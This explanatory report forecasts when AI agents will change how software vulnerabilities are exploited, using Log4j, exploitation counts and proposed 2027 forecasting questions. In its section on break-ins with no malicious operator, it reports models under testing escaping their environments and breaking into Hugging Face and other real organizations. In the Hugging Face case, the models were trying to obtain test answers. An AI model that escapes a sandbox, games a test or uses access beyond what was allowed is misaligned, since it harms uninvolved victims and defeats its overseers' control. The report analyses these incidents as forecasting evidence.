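# Forecasting when AI agents will materially change how software vulnerabilities are exploited

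## How software flaws are exploited and where AI agents come in

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner did not intend to allow, such as reading other people's files or running commands on a machine without an account. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. For decades, people have searched for vulnerabilities largely by hand, some to get them fixed and others to break in. A shortage of skilled people limited both groups.

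AI agents now do part of this work. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It issues a command, receives the result, and chooses the next command, repeating this through a task of many steps. The best agents find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. That doesn't mean attacks on real systems have changed or will change soon, because an attacker also has to get a capable agent, want to use it, and find a victim worth the trouble. Any of those can take years or never happen, so a forecast has to start from how exploitation works without AI.

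### The life of one vulnerability

Log4j is a free logging tool that programmers build into software written in Java. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces one flaw in Log4j almost day by day. The review was the first by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents.

The flaw came from a feature that a contributor proposed in July 2013, which gave Log4j a new way to look up data. The volunteers who maintain the project accepted it, and thousands of other products took it in with the rest of Log4j. On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the project, to report that the feature let outsiders run their own code on machines that used it.

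*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the usual next steps. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), sometimes through a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports. The researcher commonly gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a patch before publishing any details. Meanwhile, an authorized organization reserves a CVE identifier, an entry in the public numbering system for disclosed vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), that organization ideally publishes the record as part of the first public disclosure. A US government database then adds a severity score.

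The Log4j flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Apache worked on the fix in public instead of keeping the flaw secret for the usual 90 days, because it judged secrecy impractical for software used in so many products. It tagged a test version on December 6, and three days later a Chinese security company posted a partly hidden screenshot of a working exploit on WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. As reports of attacks appeared on Twitter, Apache moved the official patch up to December 10 and published the CVE number the same day.

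One company saw a jump in scanning, the automated search for vulnerable machines, less than two hours after publication. Five days after disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts a second. Much of the early traffic came from security researchers, whom defenders struggled to tell from criminals. Criminals used the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hackers working for states also exploited the flaw. Chinese rules require vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and the Board worried that such rules may let the Chinese government learn of serious flaws before a patch exists.

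Patching was the slow part, because organizations had no list of the products that contained Log4j and first had to find it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw, and one federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on the work. Researchers found further flaws in Log4j that December, which required more patches. The Board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

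### Zero-days, n-days and the separate jobs of an attacker

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. An n-day is already public and usually has a patch, but remains exploitable on systems whose owners have not updated them. The Log4j vulnerability was a zero-day for about a day and has been an n-day since.

Whether a flaw counts as a zero-day depends on the definition. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly count of zero-days, goes by the date of the patch, as the definition above does. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) describes zero-days as flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. By that definition, Log4j was never a zero-day, because Apache had known about the flaw for two weeks. Two honest counts for the same year can differ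 simply because they use different definitions.

Defenders can fix an n-day by installing the available patch, but with a zero-day they have to wait for one. Mosk cites an estimate that even after someone detects an attack, a zero-day stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34.

Finding a flaw, writing an exploit and running an intrusion are different jobs, often done by different people. A finder may need to show only that a program crashes. An exploit writer has to turn the crash into a way to control the program, and make that work on machines with different versions and settings. An intruder has to choose a victim, get in, gain wider permissions, reach the machines that matter, avoid detection and get something of value. Success at one job is fairly weak evidence of success at the next, and news about AI and hacking often fails to distinguish them.

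### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Attackers exploit only about 1% of published vulnerabilities within two or three months, by Mosk's count. Most of the rest lack one of four requirements: a target the attacker can reach, a reliable exploit, a motive, and a way to profit.

Attackers first need a target they can reach. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that an exploit is worth nothing without a deployed system to use it on. Yet many CVEs are in software that few people run. About a third of the CVEs in Mosk's data before April 2026, excluding the biggest US vendors and Chinese firms, came from three issuers that specialize in website plugins and small web applications. Attackers also prefer flaws they can exploit remotely. In the attack records behind *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), only 3% of the flaws required the attacker to already have access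 to the machine.

The same work found that attackers generally exploited moderately difficult flaws only when doing so gave them a lot of control over the system, but exploited easy ones however much control they gained. Researchers tended to publish demonstration exploits for easier flaws than the ones attackers chose, so a public exploit is an imperfect guide to whether attackers use a flaw.

Attackers who already have a working exploit may have little reason to look for another. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes a historical record of attacks that included fewer than twenty zero-days. Two of them were used in a combined two million attacks, while the others rarely appeared. Attackers in that literature were slow to replace their tools, taking as long as 600 days.

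Attackers already relied on a few old exploits before AI agents existed, and there are two possible explanations. If new exploits were too expensive to make, cheaper ones should change attackers' behavior considerably. If the old exploits still gave attackers access to as many victims as they could profitably attack, cheaper ones would change much less. Each explanation probably applies to some attackers. A state targeting a particular ministry needs an exploit that works on that ministry's systems, whereas a criminal gang can attack any victim who will pay.

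### What an agent changes

Agents have advanced most at finding flaws. Mosk describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, does this. Given a short instruction and access to a program, it goes through the code, proposes places where the program might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. This used to take a skilled researcher weeks. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. A memory error crashes the program, so the agent can confirm a guess with almost no effort. A missing permission check is harder to recognize because it doesn't cause a crash, and the agent needs some understanding of what the program is supposed to forbid.

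Writing exploits is also getting easier, and n-days are the natural targets because comparing the software before and after a patch points toward the flaw. Google's analysts told Greig's publication that attackers may find it easier to automate this comparison than to look for new zero-days. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that by November Google was describing a system that did the whole conversion without a human. Agents may not even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents found an exploit before the public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about". If that is typical, the private period between report and patch protects users less than it used to.

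The evidence on intrusions is more mixed. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) divided an attack into seven steps, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage, and checked whether AI's effect on each had appeared only in research or also in real attacks. They found AI in real attacks at every step, but its use in exploiting vulnerabilities was still mostly limited to research, while AI-assisted deception of people was already happening on a large scale. Their finding on exploitation is now dated, because Google has since reported an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

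An AI agent can change how vulnerabilities are exploited without being better than the best human hackers. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that it has to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. For example, an agent with mediocre skills would pose a new kind of threat if it could attack ten thousand networks at once.

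An AI agent still cannot exploit a machine it cannot reach or a flaw that has been patched, and a criminal still needs a victim who pays. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck judged in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Slow patching, however, favors attackers. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026) contrasts attackers' work, which AI readily speeds up, with checking alerts, coordinating teams and deploying patches, which must be done carefully to avoid breaking things. If exploits arrive in hours and patches still take weeks to install, the gap between them grows even if attackers become no more skilled.

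### Base rates, leading indicators and likelihood ratios

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Someone who knows only that a new CVE exists should put the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next two or three months at about 1%. The base rate depends on which past cases are used for comparison. In Mosk's data from before April 2026, attackers exploited 1.8% of the flaws in products of thirteen large US technology and finance organizations within two months, about twice the rate for most other vendors.

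A leading indicator is a measure that tends to move before the outcome does. Scanning for Log4j jumped within hours of the flaw's disclosure. Some attacks followed almost at once, but others came much later. The security company Sophos saw a wave against one type of server begin on January 19, so scanning gave the owners of those servers weeks of warning. The amount of scanning was a poor guide to the amount of exploitation, however, because researchers did so much of the scanning. Exploitation ended up below what many experts had predicted.

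A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose criminal markets offer exploits for 40% of the flaws that attackers go on to use and for 2% of the flaws that they ignore. (The figures are invented for the example.) Seeing an exploit on sale then has a likelihood ratio of 40/2, or 20. The rule for using it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

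A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%, so the flaw still probably won't be exploited.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 should barely change a forecast, however striking it looks. The rising number of CVEs is an example, because the count would rise about as much whether only defenders had adopted AI or attackers had too. At a July 2026 meeting, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security said that CVE is a naming program and that a longer list partly reflects people getting better at finding and documenting flaws (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026*, 2026).

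### From capability to harm

Between a capable model and a damaged hospital or bank lies a chain: model capability, attacker access, attacker use, observed exploitation, harm.

Capability is what a model can do in a test. It can grow without helping attackers if defenders get access to the more capable models first. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected firms, their vulnerability disclosures more than doubled, but Mosk found no matching rise in exploitation.

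Access means attackers can get a model this good, whether by paying for it, getting around its safeguards, or downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run outside its developer's control. The National Academies expect restrictions on access to do little more than delay attackers.

Use is a choice. An attacker with a capable agent may go on with stolen passwords and a three-year-old exploit because they still work.

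An attack is included in exploitation counts only if someone notices and records it. Even for the Log4j vulnerability, the Cyber Safety Review Board found no authoritative source on exploitation trends, and many organizations collected no data on its exploitation. Attackers' use of AI could therefore increase for some time before it shows up in any public count. Counts can also rise because more people are looking for attacks.

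Each link makes it harder to infer the end of the chain from its start. If each of the four steps after capability had an 80% chance given the step before, the chance of completing all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This figure is only illustrative, and it leaves out damaging attacks that nobody detects.

Harm is what victims lose in money, data or working services, and it is not proportional to the number of attacks. Seven months after attempts to exploit Log4j reached 400 a second, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used it.

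## Choosing what event to forecast

A forecast needs an event that people can later agree did or did not happen. "AI agents materially change exploitation" could refer to at least five events: a first confirmed case, more exploitation, faster exploitation, exploitation by agents without human direction, and more harm. In December 2026, two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the change has happened, because one means a first case, which can be said to have occurred, and the other means a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, which has not occurred yet.

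### Five meanings of a material shift

Several events could count as the first case. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who had a zero-day exploit, and Google said with high confidence that AI had helped them find and write it. They planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google may have stopped them before they used it in the wild. On November 16, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion with no human involved. The stolen data suggested that the hackers were mainly targeting French media, entertainment and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

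Riley notes that only two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack in the wild. Other companies thought they had seen one. Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point*, a security vendor's account of the year, says that by early July a research team had found an autonomous system attacking governments in Asia. The date of the "first" autonomous attack depends on whose reports count. A first case is also poor evidence of how common such attacks are, so none of the four questions below is about the first attack.

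The changes described by the other four meanings can happen separately. Attackers could exploit more flaws without getting faster, by going back to old ones that nobody had bothered with. They could also attack the same small share of flaws as before, but within hours instead of weeks. An agent might replace a human attacker at lower cost without changing how many flaws are exploited or how quickly. All three of these changes could happen without increasing harm if the additional attacks mostly hit small websites.

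### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Under the counterfactual test, an attack is evidence of a shift only if, without AI, it would not have happened, would have happened later, or would have hit fewer victims. An attack that meets none of these conditions is not evidence of a shift, even if the attacker used AI throughout.

"Without AI" could mean that attackers don't have AI or that nobody does. In February 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of the public disclosure, and five more within seven days. If none of the six groups used AI, taking AI away from attackers would have changed nothing. Taking it away from everyone, including the defenders who used it to find the flaw, might have left the flaw undiscovered for years and so prevented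 these attacks.

Analysts sometimes judge directly what attackers could have done without AI. Google saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". This is an informed opinion, but no one can test it by observing the same group over the same period without AI.

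Speed is easier to compare with the past, but a fast attack is not enough to show that AI sped it up. Attackers who had probably used language models to write their exploits hit hundreds of organizations four days after two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers were disclosed. In 2021, attackers began exploiting Log4j within a day of disclosure, without help from language models.

For exploitation as a whole, the usual substitute for a world without AI is the earlier trend, and the answer depends heavily on the trend assumed. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025. Suppose the count would have grown 20% a year without AI. It would reach about 183 in 2027, so if Google then counted 254, about 71 would need another explanation. If the count would have grown 40% a year, it would reach about 249 and leave almost nothing to explain. (Both growth rates are invented.)

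AI attacks may also replace attacks that would have happened anyway. A gang that uses an agent to break into one company may have skipped another that it would otherwise have attacked by hand. Investigators would see an AI attack, but the total number of attacks would not have changed.

Nobody can observe how exploitation would have developed without AI agents, so people will dispute the answer to any question that depends on it. It is better to forecast something observable and judge the cause separately. The number of vulnerabilities exploited and the delay between disclosure and exploitation can show that exploitation changed, but not why. Reports that an agent carried out an attack can show that AI took part, even if the attacker could have succeeded without it.

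### Four questions about 2027

The questions draw on four sources. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts exploited vulnerabilities. The Zero Day Clock project records the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first attacks on it. The KEV catalog is CISA's public list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, investigates break-ins for the victims.

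All four questions cover calendar year 2027, and evidence counts if it appears by September 30, 2028. This deadline gives the 2027 figure as long to mature as the 2025 figure, which comes from a study that Google published nine months after 2025 ended.

| | Resolves Yes if | Source | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Google counts at least 254 exploited vulnerabilities for 2027, twice its 2025 monthly rate | Google's published counts | If Google changes its method, use its recalculated 2025 figure as the baseline. If it publishes none, void the question. |
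| Speed | The median time from publication to first exploitation is under three days | Zero Day Clock's records for flaws published in 2027 | Include only flaws that attackers first exploited 0 to 180 days after publication. The release of exploit code is not an attack. |
| Autonomy | At least ten entries that CISA adds to the KEV catalog in 2027 have public evidence that an AI agent carried out the exploitation | The catalog, matched with reports from CISA, vendors, victims or investigators | A person may choose the targets, but the agent must run the exploitation without step-by-step direction. Leave out flaws that only models under evaluation exploited. |
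| Harm | In at least 10% of cases that began with an exploited vulnerability, AI found the flaw, wrote the exploit or ran the intrusion | Mandiant's reporting on its 2027 cases | The label "AI-enabled" is not enough. If Mandiant publishes no such share, void the question. |

**Volume.** The 127 flaws in 2025 average about 10.6 a month, so double that rate would be about 21.2 a month, or 254 a year. Figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) give an average of 17.6 a month for the first eight months of 2026.

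The count is of exploited flaws, so ten thousand break-ins through one flaw add one to it. As Greig describes it, the count includes only flaws that were both new and exploited in the period, so it would exclude any break-ins that agents carried out in 2027 through flaws from 2023.

The question could also resolve Yes for the wrong reason. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, largely because more people and machines were looking for flaws. If attackers kept exploiting the same share of disclosed flaws, Google's count would double even if their methods stayed the same. Google also warns that its zero-day figures may change as it learns of past incidents.

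**Speed.** Averages are treacherous here. Take five flaws, four of which attackers exploited 1, 2, 5 and 7 days after publication and one 300 days before. The mean is minus 57 days and the median is 2. Real figures behave the same way. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, points out that Mandiant's mean for 2023 was 5 days after Mandiant removed 15 outliers and 47 days with them included. Zero Day Clock's mean fell below zero in July 2026. Radware takes this to mean that most of the flaws were zero-days, but as the example shows, a negative mean can't establish that. (The project separately put the share of zero-days above 80%.)

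With that many zero-days, even a median over all exploited flaws would be negative, and it wouldn't measure how long defenders have to install a patch. The question therefore starts the clock at publication and leaves out earlier attacks. It also sets a 180-day limit, because recent flaws always look as if attackers exploited them faster when the slow cases haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws 1, 2, 5, 60 and 150 days after publication. The median is 5 days, but someone who looks after a month sees only the first three and gets a median of 2.

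The three-day threshold is a judgment call. It is a little less than the average wait at an organization that installs patches once a week. Before using it, a forecaster should compute the same median for 2025, in case exploitation was already that fast.

The question misses any move from patched flaws to zero-days, which could be the more dangerous change. Failed attacks could also make it resolve wrongly. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the October 21 patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP, and that most didn't work. A monitoring system that logs every attack would count failed attempts as very fast exploitation.

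**Autonomy.** CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities doesn't record whether AI was involved in the exploitation. cyber.trackr.live's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerability*, a copy of one catalog record, has a field for ransomware but none for AI or for who exploited the flaw. Someone therefore has to match catalog entries with incident reports by hand, and should publish the matches so that others can dispute them.

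A report that an agent attacked "web applications" doesn't add to this count unless it identifies the flaws. An exploit that AI wrote and a person launched doesn't count either. A flaw already in the catalog doesn't count even if agents become the only ones exploiting it, because CISA adds each flaw only once.

Google says autonomous attack tools leave noisy traces, so detection may be unusually good at the moment. If attackers learn to make the tools quieter, the count could fall while their use grows. The count could also be too high. Security companies sell protection against AI attacks, which gives them a reason to attribute incidents to AI too readily, and a few such attributions could supply the last two or three entries.

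**Harm.** A forecast of harm depends heavily on how the question is worded. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 1, 2026. To count, an attack had to make substantial use of AI, come from a state or state-linked group, and disrupt operations. A two-hour outage or a loss above $1 million could be enough. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved No.

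The AI condition was very loose. Credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or something similar was enough, and AI-written phishing emails qualified. The question's background cited a survey in which half the respondents at infrastructure organizations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. The requirements for a state attacker and real disruption must therefore have ruled out more cases than the AI condition did. For example, if a criminal gang had used an autonomous agent to shut down hospitals, the answer would still have been No.

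The harm question here does not require a state attacker, but it sets a stricter condition on the use of AI. It covers only cases that began with an exploited vulnerability because attackers already use AI widely to deceive people, and AI-assisted cases could reach 10% of all cases through phishing alone. Financial losses would be closer to what people mean by harm, but one large incident can account for most of a year's total. A share of cases is steadier, but it counts a brief intrusion the same as a month-long hospital shutdown.

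Mandiant also sees only the break-ins that victims notice and hire it to investigate. Its investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent issued the commands, which would lower the reported share. Perhaps the most likely outcome is that Mandiant never publishes the share in this form. The question should then resolve as void, because a No would treat missing data as evidence that AI did little harm.

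### A chatbot, an old exploit and a new attacker

A human attacker might ask a chatbot to fix one broken script. Google found in May that attackers use language models mostly as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Under the RAND wording, a news story calling such an attack "AI-assisted" might be enough for it to count. If nearly all attackers come to use chatbots this way, nearly all attacks will be AI-assisted, even though exploitation may be no different from before. Under the rules in the table, the attack does not count toward the autonomy question, and it counts toward the harm question only if the model wrote the exploit. It can still add to the volume count, which does not depend on the attacker's tools.

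An attack in which an agent runs an old public exploit is harder to classify, and the rules may get it wrong. The flaw is not new, it was first exploited years ago, and CISA has probably already listed it. The attack therefore doesn't count under the measures of volume, speed or autonomy, and could count only under the measure of harm.

Something close to this is already happening. According to Radware, the Israeli security company Jesta spent five days in July watching an AI agent try to take over a weakly secured server. The attackers had a list of more than 1,200 target machines, and the agent ran on a free version of a DeepSeek model. If AI's main effect is to make familiar attacks cheap enough to try on everyone, three of the four questions could resolve No in a year when exploitation changed a great deal. Anyone who uses them should also track the number of victims per flaw.

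### Break-ins with no malicious operator

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software, with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) said the models had used previously unknown flaws and had also entered accounts on four other services. According to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

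Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether this was exploitation in the wild. The victim was real, and CISA added two of the flaws to the KEV catalog. But Google's definition of a zero-day covers only flaws that someone "maliciously exploited", which might exclude these. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), treats similar break-ins by Anthropic's models as malfunctions.

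The autonomy question leaves such cases out because it is about what attackers do. This single incident produced two catalog entries, so five accidents like it would reach the threshold of ten even if no criminal or spy had used an agent. A flaw from such an accident does count if attackers later use an agent to exploit it and CISA lists it in the year in question. The incident is still some of the best evidence forecasters have about capability, since OpenAI itself said it implied that the abilities its models show in tests carry over to real systems. The harm question includes such accidents because cleaning up costs Hugging Face the same whoever started the test.

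Google's case, by contrast, would not count toward any of the four questions. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three real companies in May, during a test that an outside firm, Irregular, was running. The exercise involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Gemini got in with passwords and other credentials, not through software flaws, so no measure of exploited vulnerabilities would have included the break-ins.

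Such incidents can also go undetected. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

Even when a victim notices an attack, the first account can be misleading. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible. A question about the first autonomous attack by criminals could easily have resolved Yes that week. OpenAI identified the models as its own on July 21, disclosed the four other accounts on July 28, and published its technical report on August 27.

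## Measuring how often and how fast flaws are exploited

Of the four questions about 2027, those on the volume and speed of exploitation depend on figures that organizations already publish, so a forecaster can check how both have changed before estimating future changes. The organizations differ on what evidence of exploitation they accept and which vulnerabilities they include.

### Three ways of counting

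Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) combines its own analysts' findings with public reports it considers reliable. In its yearly review of zero-days, Charrier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm every outside report. They also say that the 14 zero-days the group found in devices such as routers and firewalls in 2025 are probably an undercount, because most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies put on ordinary computers. They add that attackers who target browsers may have become better at hiding, which would make the recent fall in browser zero-days look bigger than it was.

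CISA keeps its KEV catalog to tell US government agencies which flaws to fix. It adds a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, so the catalog can omit even a widely exploited flaw.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a much broader list, also called KEV. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. That evidence came from 79 sources. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was the first source for 70 of the flaws, and CISA was the first for 19. VulnCheck also leaves real vulnerable machines online as bait. It saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

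Google's list has 141 flaws from eight months, while VulnCheck's has 495 from six. Part of the gap comes from old flaws, which Google's count leaves out. About 30% of VulnCheck's flaws had been public for more than a year when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. The type of software also matters, as a third of VulnCheck's flaws were in systems for managing website content, mostly WordPress plugins.

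Plugins also show how a list of exploited flaws can grow for clerical reasons. VulnCheck's count rose sharply for flaws published from 2024 on, about when Patchstack and two similar companies began issuing CVE numbers for plugin flaws in bulk. Attackers may have exploited such flaws just as often before, but a list of CVEs can't include a flaw that has no number. VulnCheck issued the numbers for 34 of the 495 flaws it counted.

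The Zero Day Clock merges the CISA and VulnCheck catalogs with two European ones. Its combined list gained 852 flaws in 2025 and 674 in the first eight months of 2026. It dates each flaw by its first listing in a catalog, which can come long after the attacks began.

Because the definitions differ so much, dividing one organization's 2026 total by another's 2025 total would be meaningless. Each list is useful mainly for comparison with its own earlier totals.

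### Google's count rose by two-thirds

Google published its study on September 30, 2026. Markovic reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Exploited flaws that Google rates High Risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Even so, attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

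The totals understate the change because the periods differ in length. The monthly rate rose from 10.6 to 17.6, a factor of 1.67. The monthly averages in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026), 10.5 and 18, give growth of about 70%, although the article's subheading puts it at "almost 100%".

Some of this could be luck. Even if attackers behaved the same way every year, the count would vary. The simplest model of that variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Under this model, the uncertainty in a ratio of two rates depends only on the two counts:

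standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/127 + 1/141) ≈ 0.122

The natural logarithm of 1.67 is 0.51. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 0.27 to 0.75, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.1. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in Google's count, though the true increase could be from about 30% to 110%.

The same calculation works for the other series. The 2026 figures run through August, except VulnCheck's, which compare the first half of 2026 with the second half of 2025.

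| Exploited flaws | Earlier monthly rate | 2026 monthly rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all | 10.6 | 17.6 | 1.67 (1.3 to 2.1) |
| Google, zero-days | 8 | 11 | 1.38 (1.03 to 1.84) |
| Google, n-days, by subtraction | 2.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 (1.6 to 4.0) |
| Google, High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4.0 (2.6 to 6.2) |
| Google, all lower ratings | 8.25 | 8.25 | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4) |
| VulnCheck | 75 | 82.5 | 1.10 (0.97 to 1.25) |
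| Zero Day Clock, combined list | 71 | 84 | 1.19 (1.07 to 1.31) |

The interval for zero-days barely excludes a ratio of 1 (no change), and might include it if the monthly averages weren't rounded. The rounded averages imply about 96 zero-days in 2025 and 88 in the first eight months of 2026. If the unrounded averages were 8.4 and 10.6, the interval would include 1. If the 2025 total was instead the 90 that Charrier and colleagues counted in March, the ratio would be 1.47, with an interval of 1.1 to 2.0.

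The Poisson model also understates the uncertainty, because exploited flaws come in clusters. Attackers often need several flaws to break into one phone, and Charrier and colleagues found that chains of three or more had inflated the count of mobile zero-days in 2025. If clustering made the variance twice what the model assumes, the interval would widen to 1.2 to 2.3 for all flaws and 0.9 to 2.1 for zero-days. There would still be evidence of an overall rise, but the zero-day figures would be consistent with no change.

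The table's two rows on risk ratings show that all of the growth was in High Risk flaws. Attackers exploited 99 other flaws in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Greig's publication that the High Risk rating goes to flaws that have a notable, direct impact and no major obstacle to exploitation, and that attackers can usually exploit reliably and on a wide scale. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) likewise found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws.

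Google suggests that most of the growth came from n-days, and its rounded averages narrowly support this. Attackers exploited about seven more flaws a month than in 2025, three of them zero-days and four n-days. If there were 90 zero-days in 2025 instead of 96, the split would be roughly even.

### The choice of baseline

Part of the rise comes from measuring against 2025, which was a fairly quiet year. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that Mandiant counted 138 exploited vulnerabilities among those disclosed in 2023 (97 zero-days and 41 n-days), or 11.5 a month. Measured from 2023, the ratio is 1.53 (interval 1.2 to 1.9) instead of 1.67. The comparison is loose because Mandiant published its 2023 analysis ten months after the year ended and left out products that vendors no longer supported.

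The number of zero-days exploited each year has fluctuated for years. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. They report a range of 60 to 100 a year over five years and read this as a sign that the number was stabilizing. Eleven a month would make 132 in a full year, well above that range.

Those older totals have since changed. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported 97 zero-days for 2023 and a record 106 for 2021. By March 2026 the 2023 figure had risen to 100 and Google called that the record, so the 2021 figure must have come down. Revisions of this size hardly affect the overall ratio, but they could easily move the interval for zero-days to either side of 1.

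### Other counts and later months

Monthly additions to the broader lists rose by only 10% to 19%, compared with 67% for Google's list, but the absolute increases are similar. VulnCheck's list gained about 7.5 more flaws a month than before, and Google's about seven more. The percentages differ because VulnCheck's list was already gaining 75 flaws a month, while Google's was gaining 10.6. The extra flaws on the two lists may not be the same ones, but the slower growth of the broader lists is no reason to reject Google's figure.

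Figures from Rapid7, another security company, fall in between. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 exploited flaws among those disclosed in 2025 with severity scores of 7 or above, or about 12 a month. For July to September 2026, it tracked 43 newly exploited high- and critical-severity flaws (Pogorelec, 2026), or about 14 a month, 18% above the 2025 rate. Because one quarter has so few flaws, the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.8 to 1.7, which fits both no change and Google's increase. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, made a firmer claim, saying that people confuse an explosion in AI-driven discovery with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized".

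An eight-month average also doesn't show when the increase happened. The Zero Day Clock's combined list gained 485 flaws in the first half of 2026 and 189 in July and August, so the monthly rate rose from 81 to about 94. But Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) identified 73 high-impact flaws for urgent fixing in August, 14% fewer than in July. Its list mixes zero-days with older flaws, so it can't show whether zero-days rose or fell, but it gives no sign of a general surge that month.

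The 2026 pace would produce about 211 exploited flaws in a full year. Reaching the volume question's threshold of 254 in 2027 would require 20% more than that.

### Exploitation roughly kept up with disclosure

More flaws were disclosed in 2026. The Zero Day Clock's half-year totals add up to about 49,000 published CVEs for 2025, and it counts 57,883 for the first eight months of 2026. Attackers exploited 0.26% of these flaws in 2025 (127/49,000) and 0.24% in 2026 (141/57,883). (Google's 0.23% implies slightly more disclosures.) The 2026 share was 0.94 times the 2025 share, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.19. On these figures, the number of exploited flaws grew about as fast as the number disclosed.

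VulnCheck's figures are even less alarming. Newly exploited flaws equaled 2.7% of new CVEs in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of new CVEs grew by 45% and the number of newly exploited flaws by 10%.

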